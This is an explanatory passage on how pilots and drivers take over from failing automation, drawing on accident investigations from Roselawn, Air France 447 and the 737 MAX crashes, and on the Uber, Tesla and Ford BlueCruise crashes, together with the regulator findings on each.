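Participants in experiments also tend to expect a test. They have usually just practised with the system, and the test typically comes within the hour, whereas an owner might use the automation for months before the first urgent request. In 92 of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers are about a second faster the second time. At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 metres in a second.

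Other biases may make drivers look worse in experiments than they are on real roads. A simulated crash cannot hurt anyone, so participants may not hurry. Simulator studies have found that people drive worse just after a period of automation, but Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that it was unclear how far this applies to real roads. Only five of the experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car.

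The short average takeover times are therefore reasonable evidence for Level 3 systems that warn the driver early, keep driving in the meantime and can stop the car if nobody responds. They are much weaker evidence for Level 2, where the driver may get no warning and has to act immediately. Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

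## What happened when aircraft automation left pilots to recover?

Evidence about takeovers that end in a crash comes mainly from accident investigations. Airline accidents are unusually well documented because recorders preserve the control movements, the warnings and the pilots' voices almost second by second. In the five crashes below, two of which had the same cause, pilots had between a few seconds and several minutes to recover from something the automation had done or stopped doing.

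### American Eagle Flight 4184: a ridge of ice

On 31 October 1994, an ATR 72 turboprop flying from Indianapolis to Chicago circled on autopilot for 39 minutes while waiting to land. As it descended from 10,000 to 8,000 feet, it suddenly rolled out of control and crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) traces the accident to a ridge of ice on top of the wing. Rubber "boots" along the wing's front edge inflate to break ice off. But the aircraft had flown through freezing drizzle with larger drops than its certification covered, and ice formed behind the boots, just in front of the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft). The pilots knew they were in icing conditions. One remarked on the ice about nine minutes before the upset, and the first officer mentioned it again about two minutes before,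 but neither sounded worried. They could not tell that a ridge was forming beyond the boots' reach.

It is tempting to read this as another case of silent compensation, like Flight 006. The ice did build up over many minutes, but in the NTSB's account the force on the ailerons arrived almost instantly, through a chain of coupled actions:

1. During the hold, the crew extended the flaps to 15° to bring the nose down. This largely determined where the ridge formed.
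2. In the descent, the speed exceeded the limit for extended flaps. A warning sounded and the crew retracted them.
3. As the flaps retracted, the autopilot raised the nose to keep the selected rate of descent.
4. This increased the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. As it passed 5°, the airflow behind the ridge separated from the wing near the right aileron.
5. The separated air drove the ailerons almost to their limit within about half a second. The autopilot could not hold them and disconnected.

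The crew responded normally to a warning and the autopilot responded normally to the flaps, but together these responses set off the upset.

The pilots then had to hold the control wheel against a force of about 60 pounds and lower the nose to reduce the angle of attack. Within seconds, the aircraft had rolled 77° to the right. The pilots began to roll it back, but they also pulled the nose up, and the ailerons moved by themselves again. The aircraft made one and a quarter turns in 9 seconds. The pilots regained control of the ailerons at about 6,000 feet, in a steep dive, and the outer wings broke off as the pilots pulled out. The recording ended about 24 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

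The pilots had very little help. A repeated chirp signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but the stall warning did not sound beforehand because the angle of attack was still too low to trigger it. Their airline had not trained them to recover from extreme attitudes. ATR, the manufacturer, had warned operators of "roll axis anomalies" in freezing rain, but the NTSB found this too vague to help a crew recognise or handle the problem. A 1992 brochure even advised pilots to extend the flaps in freezing rain.

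The NTSB concluded that the crew's actions were consistent with their training and knowledge. France's accident investigator, the BEA, strongly disagreed in comments that the NTSB published as a second volume. The BEA listed the crew's failures first among the contributing factors, including poor awareness, neglect of basic procedures in known icing, and inadequate control inputs during the upset. It argued that ATR had warned operators about sudden autopilot disconnections and steep rolls, and that a more specific warning would not have changed what this crew did. While the crew waited, the captain had chatted with a flight attendant for about 15 minutes and later left the cockpit for about five.

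In its *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002), the NTSB partly accepted petitions from ATR and the French aviation authority. It amended the probable cause to remove the claim that ATR had withheld information, and to state that the aircraft was susceptible to this loss of control and the crew was unable to recover. It listed ATR's inadequate response to earlier upsets as a contributing factor instead. The NTSB also withdrew its finding that the conversation had not contributed, but still held that an average airline pilot who did not know about the aileron problem could not have recovered.

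The French criticisms are most convincing about the time in the holding pattern, when a more cautious crew might have asked to leave the icing conditions. They are less convincing about the last 24 seconds, because pulling up is a natural response to a dive and nobody had told these pilots that it could make the ailerons move by themselves.

### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951: a height of −8 feet

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air.

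The faulty reading appeared on the captain's display and the pilots mentioned the altimeter, but they could not see which systems were using the reading. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. A pilot might reasonably have expected the autothrottle to use the right altimeter too, but it normally used the left one. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) found that none of the manuals or training material for Boeing 737 pilots described this link.

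Because the height reading was below 27 feet and the flaps were extended, the autothrottle switched to "retard flare", a mode for the last moments of a landing, and idled the engines. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose as the speed fell, to keep the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping path down to the runway. Each system worked as designed for the height it received, but together they slowed the aircraft towards a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

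The approach also masked the problem. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path and had to descend and slow down at the same time. The pilots therefore expected the engines to idle. The Board's timeline starts when the aircraft left 2,000 feet:

| Time | Event | Height |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 s | The mode label changes to "RETARD" and the engines go to idle | 2,000 feet |
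| About 60 s | The crew select full landing flaps; thrust should soon increase but does not | 900 feet |
| About 75 s | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots | 750 feet |
| About 90 s | The frame around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | Between 750 and 460 feet |
| About 100 s | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, warns of a stall | 460 feet |

For the first 75 seconds, the speed and thrust looked normal for the task, and the mode label was the main sign of trouble. The crew then had about 25 seconds to notice the falling speed before the stick shaker started. After that, they had to apply full thrust and lower the nose at once.

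The first officer apparently began to add thrust within a second of the stick shaker starting, but then the captain took control. The autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the thrust levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the stick shaker started. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and Boeing's tests showed that recovering from such a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. In simulator tests, crews could recover if they applied full thrust immediately.

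The crew had more help than the crew of Flight 4184, but much of it was visual and competed with other work. The altimeter fault had no checklist. Boeing told the Board that a checklist must start from a fault the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. Because the first officer was still in training on airline routes, a third pilot was there as safety pilot to watch for anything the others missed. The safety pilot pointed out the altimeter fault, but was relaying messages to and from the cabin crew as the speed fell.

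The Board did not attribute the accident to the altimeter and autothrottle alone. The airline's rules required the captain to abandon the landing at 1,000 feet, because the engines were idling and the crew had not finished the landing checklist. The pilots failed to monitor the speed while they worked through the checklist, including nine seconds spent trying to set the speed brakes. They also did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. The Board suggested possible reasons why all three pilots missed the falling speed, but could not establish the cause.

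The Board also found that the training rules were inadequate. The captain had taken the course for this aircraft type about 13 years earlier, and the airline's regular refresher training did not include recovery from an approaching stall. The pilots could have prevented the crash without understanding the altimeter fault, but the design and training made that harder.

### Air France Flight 447: no reliable airspeed

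On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and 4 minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died.

The two co-pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected and soon realised that their speed readings were wrong, but the diagnosis was hidden from them. The flight computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. Instead, they listed the systems that had failed as a result.

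Several systems depended on the same airspeed data. Losing it disconnected the autopilot and changed how the flight computers handled the pilots' inputs. Normally, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. This protection disappeared at the same moment as the autopilot, so the crew had to hand-fly an aircraft that responded differently from usual.

The stall warning also depended on airspeed. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was deeply stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The warning could then stop if the pilot wrongly raised the nose again.

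At first, the crew only had to keep the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady until the probes cleared and valid speed readings returned, which took about a minute. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet while losing speed. It was stalling less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. From then on, the crew had to recognise the stall and push the nose down firmly. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not identify the stall either.

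A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and some of its indications could have encouraged the co-pilot who was flying to keep the nose up.

The blocked probes made the takeover necessary, but the crew's first inputs turned a manageable fault into a stall. In its 2012 final report, the BEA attributed the accident to the faulty airspeed readings, the co-pilot's inappropriate control inputs, and the crew's failure to follow the procedure or diagnose the stall. It rejected the view that design alone was to blame. To explain the pilots' behavior, it pointed to startle, poor training for this situation and confusing displays, and it doubted that crews in general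 would reliably respond to the stall warning as designers expected.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302: MCAS

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

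Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS could lower the nose by moving the stabiliser, the large tail surface in front of the elevators. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. An alert meant to warn them when the two sensors disagreed was also not working on their aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that the airline had not bought. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had responded to the first crash by issuing instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement. The Ethiopian crew could have known what to do, but they still had to recognise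 the problem amid several other warnings.

MCAS and the pilots were both controlling the aircraft's pitch. The pilots could pull the nose up with the elevators, but as MCAS moved the stabiliser further, they had to pull harder, and eventually the elevators were not enough. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS. Electric trim switches on the control wheel could reverse what MCAS had done, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after the pilot released them.

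Pilots were meant to reverse the movement with the trim switches, then turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches and adjust the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. The Lion Air captain reversed the movement more than 20 times and kept the aircraft flying for several minutes, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made much smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived.

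The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, but they had not fully reversed the nose-down movement, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The high speed put so much force on the stabiliser that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the electric motor back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft went into its final dive less than four minutes after the first movement.

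#### The four-second assumption

When Boeing assessed the danger of an unintended MCAS activation, it assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting movement within about one second and begin to correct it within another three. These times followed FAA guidance for testing flight controls. Boeing also assumed that the movement would be easy to recognise and that pilots would correct it with ordinary control inputs, using the cut-out switches if it continued.

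The difference between 4 and 35 seconds mattered because the stabiliser moved quickly. On Flight 302, the first activation moved it by about 2.5 units in 9 seconds. At that rate, a pilot who responds after 4 seconds has to reverse about 1.1 units, while one who takes 10 seconds has to reverse the full 2.5. Comparing 4 seconds with 35 is slightly unfair to the Ethiopian crew, because the 4 seconds referred to the first correction, not to the use of the cut-out switches. The crew did make earlier corrections, but these were too small.

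In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the NTSB criticised how Boeing had tested these assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it. On both accident flights, the false reading also set off a stick shaker and made the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes, so the pilots had to find the stabiliser problem among several others. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that, in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had considered the result catastrophic.

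The two investigations treated the crews differently. Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Most concerned design, certification and maintenance, but the investigators also criticised how the crew communicated and divided the work. The previous day's crew had not fully recorded the problem in the aircraft's log. Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS and said little about crew performance.

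The NTSB objected to the Ethiopian report. It agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The BEA also thought that the report neglected the crew's actions, especially before MCAS first activated. In the disputes over Flights 4184 and 302, the agency from the manufacturer's home country put more weight on the crew's actions, so national interest may have influenced the arguments. But the BEA sided with the NTSB over an American aircraft, which suggests that the criticism of the Ethiopian crew had some merit.

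A crew could have saved Flight 302, but the design made this unreasonably difficult. A safety assessment has to predict how most crews will respond, including those who are confused and busy, not just whether some crew could recover.

### A more recent surprise

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus identified a malfunction in a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, and said intense solar radiation may have corrupted the computer's data. In late November, Airbus called for changes to the software or hardware of about 6,000 aircraft.

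This case differs because the suspected fault lay inside the flight-control computer, not in a sensor or in a mode that the crew could have noticed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that the autopilot stayed on throughout and that the aircraft lost only a little altitude. The pilots had no useful warning and almost nothing to recover from, but people were hurt. When a fault causes harm within a second or two, even an ideal human response comes too late.

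### How often do crews cope?

Investigators study crashes in great detail, but many crews meet similar faults and land safely. Four of the five accidents had known precedents or close parallels in which the pilots recovered:

| Accident | Comparable events in which crews recovered | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| American Eagle 4184 | Five earlier roll upsets on the smaller ATR 42 | The flaps had stayed in, and icing had usually caused a noticeable loss of speed |
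| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Two on the same aircraft in the two days before, and four on other flights afterwards | In the four later events, the aircraft was already on the glide path and stable |
| Air France 447 | 13 earlier airspeed failures that the BEA examined | Most crews made only small changes in altitude, or descended deliberately |
| Lion Air 610 | One, on the same aircraft the previous day | A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew used the cut-out switches |

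That makes 25 recoveries, compared with five crashes if Ethiopian 302 is included. These numbers cannot give a success rate, because investigators looked for comparable events only after a crash and could not find them all. The events also differed. For instance, the BEA disputed that all five ATR upsets involved the same aileron problem. But the events show that whether a fault leads to a crash also depends on its timing, the state of the aircraft and the crew's first response.

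Manufacturers can draw the wrong conclusion from successful recoveries. In 2004, Boeing reviewed two incidents in which the autothrottle had gone into "retard flare" at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have told airlines and pilots about the fault. The recoveries in these incidents did not mean that every crew would recover, particularly when something else was hiding the problem.

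The most comprehensive study of ordinary flights is *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report by an FAA-sponsored working group of government and industry experts. The group drew on accidents, voluntary pilot reports and cockpit observations of normal airline flights. It found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become dangerous, and that the aviation system relies on this. It also found continuing weaknesses, four of which Gawron lists in *Automation in Aviation* (2019): pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, they still confuse autopilot modes, they make mistakes programming the flight management system, and the growing use of automated information can cause errors and confusion.

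*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, cites the group's finding that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights worldwide between 2007 and 2016. If the 20% applied to all of them, pilots would have handled malfunctions on about 49 million flights. There were 388 accidents in the same period, not all of which involved a malfunction.

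This is strong evidence against the idea that pilots usually fail to cope when equipment malfunctions. But most of these malfunctions were probably minor, and many had nothing to do with automation. A crew that notices a failed pump and completes a checklist has not shown that it could recover from a sudden roll. We therefore can't infer much from the 20% figure about how often crews succeed when a hidden fault requires immediate action.

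Pilots also tend to like automation. Rudisill reports in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* that they believe it has generally improved safety. Pilots in a 1998 Australian survey, summarised by Gawron, did not think automation had gone too far, but they reported trouble selecting modes, knowing which mode was on and understanding what the autopilot was doing.

Fatal airline accidents are rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. Automation is probably one reason, though better engines, navigation, training and air traffic control have also contributed. The five crashes are therefore poor evidence that automation makes flying more dangerous, but they help show how takeovers fail when a fault is hidden, several systems share it and the crew has to act quickly.

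Nobody knows exactly how rare these dangerous takeovers are, because crews do not report many of the near misses. The Dutch Safety Board found that false altimeter readings at various airlines were several times as common as pilots reported. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from flight crews in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters or the autothrottle idling the engines during an approach. The crews who experienced the fault in the two days before the crash did not report it either, because it did not recur on their return flights and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

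## What happened when driving automation relied on the driver?

Drivers usually supervise automation alone and without special training, and they often have seconds to recover where an airline crew might have minutes. In the crashes below, the automation failed to respond to a hazard or created one, and the design relied on the driver to deal with it.

### Tempe, 2018: the last 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes at up to 45 mph. The one operator on board had to watch the road and the system, and take over in an emergency.

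The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its class and earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
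|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around |
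| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back from braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | – | The operator turns the wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. The pedestrian kept walking across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, which left the operator to handle them. Operators said they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training covered them.

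### The second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator that the second had begun. Afterward, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

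The alert therefore came when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. But removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres away, and stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but the software limited it to 7 m/s². If the system had started braking at once and increased the deceleration at 5 m/s³, a simple calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been about 23 mph.

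The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two systems were coupled because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British track test with a dummy also found that the factory system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the speed.

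### What could the operator have done?

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it.

She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. However, the software's path prediction and braking were hidden from her when they mattered. The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing indicated that the software had failed to predict the pedestrian's path or was holding back the brakes.

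The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That seems right, but 2 seconds leaves little time to decide whether the car will act. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which encouraged them to wait.

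The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also cited Arizona's limited oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

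### Mountain View, 2018

Five days later, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, crashed on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, the car veered left into the area between the main lanes and a carpool ramp and hit a concrete barrier at over 70 mph.

In Mountain View, the automation steered towards a hazard, whereas in Tempe it had failed to avoid one. The steering also affected the Tesla's speed, because once the car was no longer following another, its cruise control accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributes the crash to the limits of Autopilot's steering and to the driver's lack of response, probably due to distraction by a phone game. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the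 driver as a contributing factor.

Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. In its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB calls this method inadequate because a driver can touch the wheel without paying attention to the road. The driver would probably have survived the crash if the road barrier's crash cushion had not already been damaged.

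### Ford BlueCruise, 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera tracks their eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes eight days apart. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 75 mph hit a stationary Honda in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and two people died. Neither Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

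Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars did not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car at high speed, and sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph rule. Automatic emergency braking was a separate function, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

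On the 70 mph road in San Antonio, then, only the driver could be expected to respond to a stopped car. But a driver who had seen their own car slow down for stationary traffic at 60 mph had no obvious reason not to expect the same at 70.

The driver-monitoring camera issued an alert if the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore watch the road only about 4% of the time without triggering an alert. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total and spent most of the rest looking at the screen showing navigation directions. The system still classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but none in the last 5 seconds.

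The Honda had been in a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver without cruise control had narrowly avoided it moments earlier, so the hazard was hard to notice, but not impossible.

The driver's conduct explains much more of the Philadelphia crash. She had been drinking and was probably using her phone. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured her alcohol level at 0.126 g/dL, compared with the state's legal limit of 0.08. But Ford's design allowed hands-free driving at 27 mph above the speed limit in a work zone, and the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor. The NTSB also found that the camera could mistake looking at a phone held in front of the driver for looking at the road.

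### NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has looked for such patterns in a much larger set of crashes. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

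| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost its grip and left the road, for instance in the wet | 145 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least 10 seconds, and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. Among the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

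These times show that most of the drivers could have seen the hazard, but they don't show when the drivers could have known that the car would not respond to it. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still waited for the automation to act. The sample also excludes drivers who noticed a hazard and avoided a crash.

In an accidental switch-off, the driver unintentionally took over only part of the driving. Turning the wheel could cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving, so a driver who did not notice would believe that the car was still steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than 5 seconds after the driver's input. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering when the driver turned the wheel and resumed it afterwards. Tesla's system resisted the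 driver's corrections and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with capabilities that encouraged drivers to trust it, creating a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role.

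### Did the 2023 recall work?

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. Tesla remotely updated the cars' software with more prominent warnings and other changes meant to keep drivers engaged and reduce confusion about modes.

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and opened a review of the recall the same day. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests and 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and drivers could easily switch it off again. According to Fortune (2024), this included a stronger slowdown to alert drivers that Autopilot had disengaged. The safety engineer Philip Koopman doubted that there was much analysis behind the claim that the changes would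 improve safety.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether the update reduced the problem, because NHTSA did not report how many crashes to expect without it. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

### Supervised self-driving under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. Its supervised form is still a Level 2 system, and NHTSA has two main investigations into FSD.

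The first investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before a recall. It now covers about 3.2 million cars. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian news summary, reports that NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more. FSD should warn drivers when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, but *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on the consumer site CarComplaints, reports that NHTSA found evidence that FSD could miss the problem or warn too late. Tesla has updated the warning function, but NHTSA remains concerned.

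In October 2025, NHTSA opened the second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports that the investigation covered 2.9 million cars and that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December 2025. Many drivers said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically.

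A driver supervising an automated car has little time to step in if it fails to brake for a red light. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and normally brakes at 3 m/s². It should start braking about 67 metres before the line, so until then the driver has no sign that anything is wrong. Hard braking, at 7 m/s², takes about 29 metres to stop the car. The driver therefore has 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, in which to notice that the car is not slowing down and brake hard. Braking earlier is safer, but the driver would then be doing the car's job at every red light.

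By early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed either investigation or obtained a recall from one. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla's first Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over. NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day.

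### What crash counts cannot show

A count of crashes says little about risk unless we also know how far the cars travelled with the automation on, and what share of the crashes the manufacturer knows about. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 100 | 10 |
| Miles with automation on | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.1 | 0.2 |
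| Share of crashes the company learns about | 80% | 20% |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.125 | 1 |

Company A reported ten times as many crashes, but its cars crashed only an eighth as often per mile.

The real data have both problems. Tesla's cars send crash data mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Most of the other companies NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes. Ford submitted 35 reports of Level 2 crashes to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, and at least 16 of them originated with the driver or a representative. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. We therefore cannot conclude from Ford's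 lower number of reported crashes that BlueCruise is safer than Autopilot.

Drivers use these systems largely on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Comparing even an accurate crash rate for the systems with the rate for all manual driving would therefore make the automation look safer than it is.

NHTSA's main findings do not depend on mileage. Investigators do not need to know how many miles other drivers travelled to establish that a hazard was visible for 10 seconds and that the driver never braked. NHTSA said it relied on such details, not on a simple comparison of crash rates. But this evidence cannot show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

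### Were the drivers simply inattentive?

Manufacturers answer that they warned drivers, who then failed to pay attention. Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. After the BlueCruise report, a Ford spokesperson said the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KTVZ reported. Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol, according to Shepardson.

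The evidence supports much of this. The NTSB cited driver distraction in the probable cause of all four crashes described above, and most of the hazards NHTSA timed were visible for several seconds. In Philadelphia, a sober driver obeying the speed limit would have had a much better chance of stopping.

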